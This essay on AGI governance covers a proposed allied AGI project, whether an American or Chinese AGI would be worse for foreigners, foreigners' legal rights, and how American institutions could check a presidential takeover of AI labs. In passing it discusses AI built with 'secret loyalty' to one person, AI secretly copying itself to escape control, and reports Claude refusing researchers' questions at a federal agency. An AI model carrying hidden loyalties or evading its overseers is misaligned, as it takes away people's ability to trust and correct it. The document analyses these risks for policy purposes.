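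Forethought replies that governments set up Intelsat in only two years. Congress passed the founding law in August 1962, members signed the interim agreements in August 1964, and the first satellite launched in April 1965. The United States kept the talks quick by negotiating with a small group and leaving the hardest questions for later. Intelsat also bought its technology from private contractors, as the proposed AGI project would. As for secrecy, five of the proposed founders already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information.

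Two years is quick for a treaty but slow for AI, since it is more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of the average American lead over China. American companies could keep working during the talks, however. The Europeans in 1964 took the best deal on offer because their satellite technology was not good enough to build a rival system. Today's allies have more to bargain with, and Forethought accepts that this might make the talks slower.

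Forethought would keep the project fast mainly by letting Washington decide nearly everything, but the allies can't check the decisions left to Washington. A longer list of major decisions, those the allies can check, would make the project safer against an American president but also more likely to get stuck.

### One project or several

A joint project would also be a new centre of power, with few competitors. Members would agree not to train any model using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without the project's approval, and the project could change that threshold. Forethought wants a monopoly, at least for a short time, so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments without losing its lead. A commenter on MacAskill and Hadshar's note thinks this gets the priority wrong, and would design global governance to survive as many simultaneous failures as possible. Another points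 out that no system of government has ever faced leaders who could seize so much power so quickly.

In a Forethought note of December 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson prefer several competing Western projects to one. Hadshar also wrote the report on Intelsat with MacAskill. The two positions are compatible, because she and MacAskill say only that a joint project could work and leave open whether anyone should want one.

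Hadshar and Davidson argue that rival laboratories watch one another and also have to sell good AI to the public to survive, which spreads AI's power around. A monopoly could keep its best systems for itself, and outsiders would find it harder to discover whether those systems had a secret loyalty, a hidden instruction that makes an AI serve one person. To stop one company from pulling far ahead, the government could require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model.

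They concede that a single project might be more secure and more cautious, and that the danger of AI escaping human control might outweigh the danger of concentrated power. They put the risk of AI escaping control below 10 per cent, which is lower than many other people's estimates.

A treaty would partly address the worry about the American government's control over a merged project, because eight other governments would have some independent power over it. Competing American companies restrain the president much less, because they all have to obey his government's laws and any of them might end up under his direct control. But most of those eight governments have no leading laboratory of their own, so they might miss an AI system's secret loyalty that a rival company's engineers would catch.

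Some combination of the two seems better than either alone. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then share its models with many companies that would adapt and sell them. Forethought's treaty could accommodate this and also lets the project hire more than one company to build AGI. But choosing a company is a major decision, so Washington could veto any contractor it didn't trust.

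## The case that it matters less whether the United States or China wins

Most of the world's people are neither American nor Chinese, and neither government would give them a vote in its AGI project. Tomás B., a LessWrong user who belongs to this majority, asked in April 2025 why he should expect an American AGI to be better for him than a Chinese one. His post, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, drew more than 80 comments. Many defended the United States, but some gave serious reasons to think it matters less than Americans suppose which country wins.

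### Would the constitution outlast the victory?

In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter sanyer argued that superintelligence would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage at home as well as abroad. A president with that much power would no longer depend on Congress, the courts or the voters, so the American constitutional checks would fail soon after the project succeeded. A commenter on OscarD's essay also doubts that Western government would survive AGI, wherever it was first built. Despite a family history with the CCP, this commenter leans slightly towards a future that the Party dominates, but calls both possibilities incredibly risky.

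Another LessWrong user, mako yass, replied to sanyer that such a seizure of power would need too many accomplices. A company would have to find talented researchers who were all willing to do something horrible and illegal, trusted one another not to cut anyone out at the last moment, and could hide the plan from the state. Sanyer answered that the researchers could be AI systems, under orders to make later systems secretly loyal to one person. Military commanders could also openly demand AI that obeys every order, on the grounds that a weapon shouldn't make its own decisions.

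Mako yass's point about private companies is good but weaker for a state-run project. Such a project would not need to hide the plan from the government, which could use secrecy laws to stop staff from sharing what they know with each other. The government would still need some staff to cooperate, at least until AI could do their work.

Sanyer's argument is about what a leader could do after getting obedient AGI. Two leaders who would be equally dangerous at that point might face very different obstacles in getting there. An American president has to get money from Congress, keep staff who can resign and talk to reporters, and face elections. Xi Jinping's constraints lie mostly inside his own party.

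Jackson Wagner, another commenter, puts most weight on the elections. He thinks that if AI upended ordinary people's incomes, American politics would shift quickly, perhaps even towards a socialist state that paid lip service to capitalism. In his view, the country would get a couple of chances to change direction before anyone could lock in the long-term future, while China might get none. The commenter Afterimage, who is not American, expects both governments to take control of the leading projects. Afterimage thinks the best argument for the United States is that someone more ethical may soon replace Trump.

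Whether that helps depends on when AGI arrives. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If AGI arrived in 2027 or 2028, as Aschenbrenner predicted, the wide range of possible American governments would be irrelevant, because Trump's would be the one in office. If it took ten more years, Americans would have voted in at least two presidential elections first. Elections can also make things worse. One commenter suggests that earlier administrations might have kept behaving democratically out of bureaucratic inertia, even with overwhelming power, but that the current one would eagerly exploit that power.

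### A party that wants brakes

Victor Shih, a political scientist who directs the 21st Century China Center at UC San Diego, thinks the CCP cares as much about being able to stop AI as about building it. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, he cited Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier he expects to be in charge of AGI, who had said at Davos that China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were. Shih thinks the Party fears that someone, perhaps even one of its own members, will use AI to take its power.

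He therefore expects the Party to place people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI, with authority to stop it. He is "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut its AI down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team with that power. He is inferring this from other companies, but the inference is reasonable.

Shih was talking about political control, but his point also bears on the danger of AI escaping human control. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argues that autocrats usually fear any opposition, and that a superintelligence could be a powerful adversary. If escape is the main danger, a party obsessed with keeping power might stop a system that behaved suspiciously sooner than a government that left the decision to competing companies.

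China has shown that it will slow its own laboratories for other reasons. Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval to buy them. When he wrote in 2026, American officials' remarks suggested that Nvidia had not sold any. He also notes that the Chinese government reviews models before their public release. But China's chip policy probably reflects a wish to build up its own chip industry, so it is weak evidence that Beijing would give up a lead because a model looked dangerous.

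When Patel asked what would make the Party shut AI down, Shih gave the example of AI producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could remove it. An AI that was secretly copying itself to other computers might produce no forbidden material, so the people watching for subversion could miss it unless they also had the technical skill to look for it.

Somebody would also have to report the problem. In December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a new illness that looked like SARS. Police reprimanded him for spreading false information, and he died of COVID-19 weeks later, before the authorities withdrew the reprimand. An engineer at a Chinese AI laboratory could warn superiors privately, and they might act quickly if they believed the Party was in danger. But they could also suppress the warning to protect their careers,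 and going to the press would be extremely risky for the engineer.

In the LessWrong discussion, Erich Grunewald thinks the outside world would be less likely to hear about near-disasters and reckless decisions in a Chinese project than in an American one. Another commenter replied that leading laboratories publish little in any country. That is partly true, but American staff have resigned in protest and publicly explained why. A secret government project would reduce this American advantage by making disclosure a crime.

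OscarD expects a Chinese lead to reduce the chance of keeping AI under control. China is behind, so any lead it gained would probably be narrow, and both countries would be racing hard. He concedes that the Chinese state would probably have merged the country's AI projects by then, which might leave more room for safety work, but he thinks this effect is fairly weak.

Even if he is right, a race could cancel the benefit of an American victory. One LessWrong commenter uses illustrative figures of a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the United States wins and 22 per cent if China does. If racing to guarantee an American victory raised the American figure by more than seven points, it would be riskier than letting China win.

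The Party's power to stop AI systems would also protect its own rule. A leader who can stop any AI system in the country can stop the ones his opponents use, so the control that makes an AI's escape less likely also makes unchecked rule more likely. Shih's argument should therefore appeal mainly to people who think losing control of AI is by far the greater danger.

### Authoritarian at home, aggressive abroad

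A foreigner might reasonably care more about how China treats other countries than about how it treats its own citizens. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei in Current Affairs, argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic and does not by itself make a country a threat to others. It says outsiders should ask whether a state is aggressive, and it judges the United States far worse than China on that measure. Its examples include the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after 9/11, the seizure of Venezuela's president and Trump's threat to take Greenland by force.

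Nonzero's *Winning the AI race could be bad* questions whether American dominance of the planet would be good, even assuming that China is more authoritarian. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter who prefers American values worries that Americans regard them as universal truths. A Chinese government might be content to leave foreigners to customs it considers inferior, while an American one might feel obliged to correct them.

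The American record is a strong reason not to assume that a democracy will be gentle abroad. But Current Affairs compares a country that has been able to send armies almost anywhere since 1945 with one that has only recently become a major military power. China invaded Vietnam in 1979, claims most of the South China Sea and refuses to rule out taking Taiwan by force. Its restraint while it was weaker is not enough to show whether a much stronger China would behave like the United States.

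Domestic repression can also cross borders. Hong Kong's national security law of 2020 is written to cover offences that foreigners commit outside the territory. In July 2023 Hong Kong's police offered HK$1 million each for information leading to the arrest of eight activists living abroad, one of them an Australian citizen.

A decisive strategic advantage would make the distinction between home and abroad much less useful, because foreigners would in effect become the winner's subjects without becoming its citizens. They would need to know how the winner treats people who are under its power but have no vote. Part of the answer can already be found in the law, because governments spy on foreigners, imprison them and sometimes kill them, and some of these cases have gone to court.

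### Foreigners in American courts

In 1986 American drug agents searched two houses in Mexico belonging to René Verdugo-Urquidez, a Mexican citizen whom the United States already had in custody. Mexican officials had approved the searches, but the agents had no American warrant. The Supreme Court upheld the searches in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990). The Fourth Amendment protects "the people" from unreasonable searches, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist read this to mean members of the national community and others with a sufficient connection to the country. He wrote that any limits on searching foreigners' property abroad would have to come from diplomacy, treaties or legislation.

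Foreigners did better in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). Lakhdar Boumediene, a Bosnian citizen born in Algeria, had been a prisoner at the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba since January 2002. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that he could ask a federal judge to decide whether his detention was lawful, a right known as habeas corpus. Cuba is formally sovereign over the base, but the United States controls it completely, and the majority thought a government should not be able to escape the Constitution by choosing where to hold prisoners.

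The reasoning in *Boumediene* might matter if the United States won the race. If it ran another country through drones and automated surveillance, it might control that country about as thoroughly as it controls Guantánamo, and a lawyer could argue that people there should have the right to habeas corpus. American judges have been reluctant to go that far. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to extend *Boumediene* to foreigners whom American forces had captured elsewhere and were holding at Bagram airbase in Afghanistan. In 2020 the Supreme Court restated the general rule that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. Boumediene himself waited more than seven years at Guantánamo before his release, far longer than anyone expects a lead in AI to last.

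For most foreigners, surveillance is the more likely problem. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008 and renewed in 2024, lets the government compel American companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures once a year but doesn't approve individual targets. The government reported about 290,000 targets for 2024. It can target foreigners abroad if it expects to obtain foreign intelligence from them, even if it doesn't suspect them of a crime.

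In April 2024 an amendment that would have required a warrant to search this material for Americans' communications failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 tie. It would have protected Americans but not the foreigners at whom the programme is aimed.

In 2022 President Biden signed an executive order that lets people in countries the attorney general approves, including Britain and the EU states, complain about American surveillance to a review body within the executive branch. That body can order the intelligence agencies to delete data. But a later president could end this protection simply by withdrawing the order.

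### Germany, Britain and France

In May 2020, by contrast, the German Constitutional Court ruled that the privacy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press protect foreigners abroad against the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. Foreign journalists and Reporters Without Borders had challenged a law that let the BND monitor foreigners' communications abroad. The government argued that the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, did not protect them there. The court held that the Basic Law binds all German state authority, with no exception for what the state does abroad or to foreigners.

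The court allowed the surveillance to continue but told parliament to limit its purposes, give journalists and lawyers special protection, and create independent supervisors with the power to review the BND's work. The old rules stayed in force until the end of 2021, and a new supervisory council of senior judges and prosecutors started work in 2022.

The journalists could not prove that the BND had read their messages, but the German judges accepted that this was likely enough. When lawyers and journalists challenged section 702 in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the American Supreme Court dismissed the case because they could not show that the government would certainly intercept their communications. Victims of a secret AGI project would have the same problem, and a German court would be much more likely to hear them.

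Germany's protection of foreigners has limits too. In July 2025 the Constitutional Court rejected a complaint by two Yemenis whose relatives had died in an American drone strike. The United States had relayed data for its drones through its base at Ramstein in Germany. The judges accepted that Germany can sometimes have a duty to protect foreigners abroad from another state, but found no such duty in this case. The court might also reject a complaint from a foreigner harmed by an American AGI running partly in German data centres.

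Britain's protection for people abroad comes largely from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Joshua Wieder, an American in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian in Berlin, believed British intelligence might have intercepted their messages. A British tribunal refused to examine their complaints because the two men were outside the country. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the Strasbourg court ruled that the interference with their privacy took place in Britain, where officials would search and read the messages. It compared this to searching someone's house in Britain while the owner was abroad.

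This reasoning would apply well to an AGI project, because much of its surveillance would happen inside data centres. If a British government used AGI in Britain to analyse a Brazilian's messages, she could probably rely on the European Convention on Human Rights even if she had never visited Europe. She could not count on the same protection against a British drone in Brazil, because the *Wieder* judgment concerns what officials do on British soil. Parliament could also take Britain out of the Convention.

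French law gives foreigners abroad less protection. An act of November 2015 lets the prime minister authorise surveillance of international communications. Anyone who suspects they are being watched in this way can ask an independent commission to check, but only the commission can take the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

### Foreigners under Chinese law

China's constitution commits the state to protecting the lawful rights and interests of foreigners only on Chinese territory, and it guarantees the privacy of correspondence only to citizens. Ordinary statutes sometimes go further. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 covers anyone whose data an organisation handles inside China, whatever their nationality, so a foreigner could in principle use it against a Chinese company.

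A state-run AGI project would be hard to challenge in Chinese courts. They cannot strike down a statute for breaching the constitution, and the Administrative Litigation Law stops them from hearing cases about acts of state in defence or foreign affairs. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 lets the intelligence agencies operate abroad and requires Chinese companies and citizens to help them. It also requires the agencies to respect human rights, but a foreigner abroad has no independent court in which to enforce that requirement.

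### What a citizen of a third country could expect

If the United States won, people in Brazil or Nigeria would have few rights against the project and would depend heavily on Americans restraining their own government for American reasons. That could still help them a great deal, because they would also be safer if Congress cut off the project's money or a court shut it down. They would get much less help if the president used AGI against people abroad in a way that most Americans supported or never found out about.

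After a Chinese victory, the same person's life would depend on what the Party wanted from their country. If it wanted only trade and silence about Taiwan, daily life might change little. But if its demands grew, no Chinese court or opposition party could block them on a foreigner's behalf.

Which country a person should fear more would depend heavily on their nationality. A Taiwanese or Filipino citizen has much more to fear from China, while a Cuban or an Iranian has good reason to fear the United States more. Allies of the United States used to expect better treatment than others, but one commenter in the LessWrong discussion says that this was obvious until recently and no longer is. Danes would probably agree, because the United States has sought to acquire Greenland, which is part of their kingdom.

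For someone with no quarrel with either country, an American victory still looks somewhat better because Americans have more chances to correct an abuse, at least if AGI does not become decisive within one presidential term. A German victory would offer the best legal protection, but Germany is very unlikely to win.

Grunewald thinks that people can rarely choose between AGI in the United States and AGI in China, and that they can more often influence whether China gets it three months or a year after the Americans. Graylin doubts that any lead would last, and points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. He puts the current gap at two or three months, much less than Epoch AI's average of seven. Part of his evidence is that Chinese models are popular and cheap, which is weak evidence that they match the best American ones. He has also spent 35 years helping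 American companies build technology businesses in China.

If he is right, third countries could play the two powers off against each other, as many did during the Cold War. This would give their citizens some protection that did not depend on American or Chinese law, but they would also face two governments that could use AGI against them.

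## How far would the American separation of powers bind the project?

Suppose that early in 2027 the American president, without asking Congress, signs an order taking over the country's leading AI laboratories. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI must put government work ahead of everything else in their data centres, accept federal managers and keep their best research secret. The separation of powers, which divides government among an executive, a legislature and courts that can each block the others, gives Congress and the judges several ways to stop him. Most are slow, and some work only if people outside the project find out about it.

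### The power to give the order

The president's lawyers would probably start with the Defense Production Act. It lets him force companies to accept contracts and put them ahead of other work, but it no longer lets him take property. Congress let that power, which was in the original 1950 Act, lapse in 1953, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense points out. The lawyers would therefore have to write the takeover as an enormous set of compulsory contracts. To control the general distribution of chips, the president would have to find that they were scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without badly disrupting the civilian market.

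He could probably make that claim easily. Administrations of both parties have kept widening the meaning of national defence, according to Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most government intervention in the economy. On 22 October 2026, less than two weeks before the midterm elections and with fuel prices surging, Trump invoked the Act to support oil production and refining.

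A president may not need to issue an order to make a company comply. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* retells a Washington Post report about Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in late 2026. Three people told the Post that Pentagon officials discussed using the Act as leverage to make the board take him back. The Act gives nobody the power to choose a company's chief executive, but one official said it could force Nvidia to shift production to military projects. The Pentagon says the conversations never happened, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board did not feel threatened. If the report is true, it sets a worrying precedent, because when a company gives in to a private threat, there is no order for a court to review.

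Congress's one strong hold over the Act is that it expires. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that the Act has always needed periodic renewal. It lapsed in October and November 2025 and was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. Trump's use of it that October suggests that Congress had renewed it again. Congress normally needs two-thirds of both chambers to take a power away from an unwilling president, because he can veto the repeal, but either chamber can end the powers in this Act by refusing to renew it. Agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse, but existing ones continue, so a president who expected a lapse would sign contracts before it began.

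The president could also declare a national emergency, which unlocks special powers in well over a hundred statutes. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but since a 1983 Supreme Court decision it has needed the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the votes needed to override him.

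### The money

A takeover would need little public money at first. The companies have already built the data centres, and they could keep raising money from investors while they worked for the government. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. That is more than two and a half times the $30.8 billion that federal agencies had committed to 49 equity and similar deals since January 2025, according to Observer's *Nvidia's Governance Gaps* (2026).

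These government stakes are a possible route to control. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, calls them bids for control without an exit strategy, which seems too strong for the best-known one, the government's 9.9 per cent of Intel. That stake came with no seat on the board, and officials agreed to vote with the company's directors. But the government paid for it with money Congress had already set aside as grants for chip makers, so it did not need a new vote in Congress. A president could try the same with an AI laboratory and ask for more rights.

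Over several years, the project would probably need funding from Congress, which can attach conditions. For example, the stopgap law that funded the government until 11 December 2026 barred the Pentagon from starting new production programmes, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

A determined president can get around a refusal of funds, however. After a 35-day government shutdown in the winter of 2018–19, Congress gave Trump $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border instead of the $5.7 billion he wanted. He then moved about $6 billion from military budgets to the barriers. A judge blocked part of the spending in May 2019, but in July the Supreme Court let it go ahead while the case continued, and contractors were still building when Trump left office. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided,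 but prosecutors have apparently never charged anyone with it.

### What Congress would know

Members of Congress can vote to fund a project without knowing that it exists. The army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942 and had spent about $2 billion on it by the end of 1945. At first, officials hid the money in larger military budgets. In February 1944, when the sums had become too big to hide, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and two colleagues briefed three House leaders. They briefed four senators that June. Five members of the House Appropriations Committee visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in the spring of 1945. Officials had told perhaps a dozen of the 531 members of Congress about the project before the bombing of Hiroshima.

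Senator Harry Truman came close to finding out about the Manhattan Project. He ran a committee that investigated waste in war spending, and in 1943 he began asking about the project's plants. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to stop, and he did. Truman got a full briefing only after Franklin Roosevelt died and he became president.

Congress oversaw the nuclear program much better after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the program from the army to a civilian commission and created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee it. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee also had its own staff and could draft laws, so it was unusually powerful. But it often wanted more weapons than the president did, and one of its chairmen, Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. Members who know a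 project's secrets can come to share the ambitions of the people running it, particularly when they think a rival is close behind. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

Permanent committees now oversee the armed forces and intelligence agencies. But for the most sensitive military programmes, the defence secretary can limit reports to the chairs and senior opposition members of the defence committees. That can be as few as eight people, compared with the seven Stimson's group briefed in 1944.

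The White House has also begun to restrict what contractors tell Congress. On 20 November 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14438, described in Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026). Contractors must alert the White House as soon as Congress asks about their work for the executive branch, and must withhold material that the White House considers confidential. Agencies must consider cancelling the contracts of contractors that disobey. The order covers tens of thousands of businesses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). It would almost certainly cover a laboratory in a state-run project.

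A committee could respond with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, but enforcing one can take years. In April 2019 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. He testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office.

### The companies go to court

The best precedent for the laboratories is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he thought would endanger the troops. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him. Truman returned the mills at once, and the strike went ahead.

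Judges still use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson had defended an earlier seizure as Roosevelt's attorney general, so he knew the president's arguments well. He sorted presidential acts into three categories:

1. Congress has authorised the act, openly or by implication. The president then has his own powers plus any that Congress can give him, and courts will usually uphold what he does.
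2. Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result may depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. The act goes against what Congress wants. The president's power is then at its lowest, and he can win only if the Constitution gives the matter to him alone.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had passed laws on seizing property and Truman had not followed them. In a case about AI laboratories, the government would claim the first category and cite the Defense Production Act. The companies would claim the third, and could argue that in 1953 Congress deliberately gave up the power to requisition property. They would have a strong case if federal managers were running the laboratories, but the president's chances would be much better if the order only told the companies to serve the government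 first.

The Supreme Court's tariff ruling would help the companies too. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, on 20 February 2026, the court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not allow a president to impose tariffs. The 1977 act lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that this did not include taxing them. Trump announced a replacement tariff, but it could last only 150 days without Congress's approval. Roberts and two other conservative justices also wrote that a president can claim a power of such economic importance only if Congress has clearly granted it. A takeover of the AI industry would be at least as important, and the Defense Production Act does not mention one.

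The companies would also have to win in time, and cases move at very different speeds:

| Dispute | First ruling against the government | Final ruling | What happened meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills, 1952 | 3 weeks | 8 weeks, Truman lost | The government kept the mills for most of the case |
| Border wall money, 2019 | 14 weeks | None on the main question | The government spent much of the money |
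| Emergency tariffs, 2025 | 4 months | Just over a year, Trump lost | The government collected more than $100 billion |
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, 2026 | 3 weeks, on one of two legal grounds | None by late November | The exclusion continued on the other ground |

Eight weeks would probably be quick enough to stop an AGI project in its early stages, but a year might be too slow if the laboratories were already close to AGI.

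All these cases also needed somebody willing to sue. Aschenbrenner expects the laboratories to join a national project more or less voluntarily, and a company with a generous contract has little reason to challenge it. Individual members of Congress usually cannot sue over a loss of legislative power. A rival company that lost its supply of chips would have a better claim, but the government might invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep sensitive evidence out of court and sometimes ends the case.

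### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The first real test of the separation of powers over frontier AI began as a contract dispute. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the court's opinion, describes what followed. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term, and Anthropic refused. News reports at the time said that Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

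On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures within weeks, and in August she ruled that the designation under the first statute was unlawful. She found that the Pentagon had punished the company for its criticism, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the second statute.

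The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. Lin read the first statute as treating a supplier as a risk only if it has a bad motive, while the Washington majority decided that the second, a 2018 procurement law, has no such requirement. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear a refusal in the middle of an operation, because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and the company had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms. The majority also held that judges should read unclear wording in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the second statute also required malicious intent.

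Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, but the ruling does not ban it from the rest of the government. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars, a figure that no court has assessed.

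The dispute is fairly reassuring about the independence of companies, since Anthropic defied the Pentagon, won one of its two cases and still raised a record sum from investors. It offers less reassurance about the courts, because the Pentagon was acting as a customer, and customers have wide freedom to choose their suppliers. An order under the Defense Production Act would instead force Anthropic to supply a model, perhaps without its restrictions, and no court has decided whether that is lawful. If judges again read unclear wording in the government's favour, the president would start with an advantage.

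### What a hostile Congress could do

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. A count a few days later gave them at least 252 of the 435 House seats and 54 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. From January they can choose committee chairs, issue subpoenas and refuse to pass spending bills that the president wants.

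Democrats cannot easily pass laws that Trump opposes. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. Even if Democrats won every race still undecided in that count, they would have 277 House seats and 56 Senate seats. After the election, Trump said, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us" (Boston 25 News, *Election 2026*, 2026).

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 shows how hard it can be for Congress to restrain a president who has already acted. It requires the president to tell Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days, or at most 90, unless Congress approves. Presidents have usually sent the reports, but they have found ways around the deadline. Barack Obama's lawyers argued in 2011 that bombing Libya for months did not count as "hostilities". Congress passed resolutions against American involvement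 in Yemen in 2019 and against war with Iran in 2020, but Donald Trump vetoed both.

Congress again failed to limit the president's military action in 2026. In January, after American forces had seized Venezuela's president, the Senate voted 51 to 50 to block a resolution against further action there, with Vice-President J.D. Vance breaking the tie. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, and in early March both chambers rejected resolutions to end American involvement. The conflict was still restricting energy shipments in late October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

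Congress has been slow to deal with AI too. Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, is considering requiring companies to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Congress does not appear to have acted on the Force itself.

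Two companion bills would go much further than Clayton. They would halt AI training runs that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations until a federal safety review was in place, and would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Both are still in committee (Landes 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*). Trump would very probably veto them.

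Congress is strongest when the president needs something from it. A simple majority in either chamber can deny him new money or let the Defense Production Act lapse. If he already has the contracts, the computing power and enough private money, he can hold out.

### Removing the president

The House can impeach a president by a simple majority, and Democrats will have one. Conviction needs two-thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 were present, 11 to 13 Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Seven Republicans voted to convict Trump in February 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, the most senators ever to vote to convict a president of their own party. The vote still fell ten short of conviction.

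The House can impeach a president quickly, as it did in 12 weeks in 2019 and one week in 2021. Conviction is harder, and no Senate has ever convicted a president. Richard Nixon resigned in August 1974, six months after the House authorised an inquiry, when he faced almost certain removal. The Supreme Court had forced him to hand over recordings of his conversations, and Republicans deserted him once they knew what was on them. A president running a secret AGI project might leave equally damaging evidence, but someone outside his circle would have to obtain it.

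A president now has less reason to fear prison than Nixon did. In *Trump v. United States*, on 1 July 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers. They have at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts and none for unofficial ones. Judges can still block an unlawful order, and the officials who carry it out do not share the president's immunity. But the president can pardon them for federal crimes. He can also dismiss officials who refuse until he finds one who will comply, as Nixon did in 1973 when the Justice Department's two most senior officials left rather than fire the prosecutor investigating him. Voters cannot choose a new president until November 2028, which may be too late to check a project that began in early 2027.

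### Does the law restrain presidents at all?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that the law barely restrains a modern president. Crises move faster than legislatures, and the executive has most of the information. Congress therefore passes broad laws that leave the details to the president, and judges are reluctant to overrule him until the danger has passed. Posner and Vermeule do not conclude that America is close to dictatorship, because they think politics restrains a president where the law cannot. He needs public support and must persuade people that he is acting in good faith.

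Jack Goldsmith was much more optimistic in *Power and Constraint* (2012). He had run the Justice Department office that advises presidents on the law, and had withdrawn some of its opinions on torture and surveillance. He argued that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, more people were watching the president than ever before. Reporters exposed secret programmes, lawyers sued on behalf of prisoners, and inspectors general investigated their own agencies. Together they forced George W. Bush to change or abandon several policies.

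The steel and tariff cases count against Posner and Vermeule. In each case, a president who claimed to be dealing with an emergency lost on a policy he cared about and gave up the power the court said he did not have. The Manhattan Project and the War Powers Resolution fit their theory much better.

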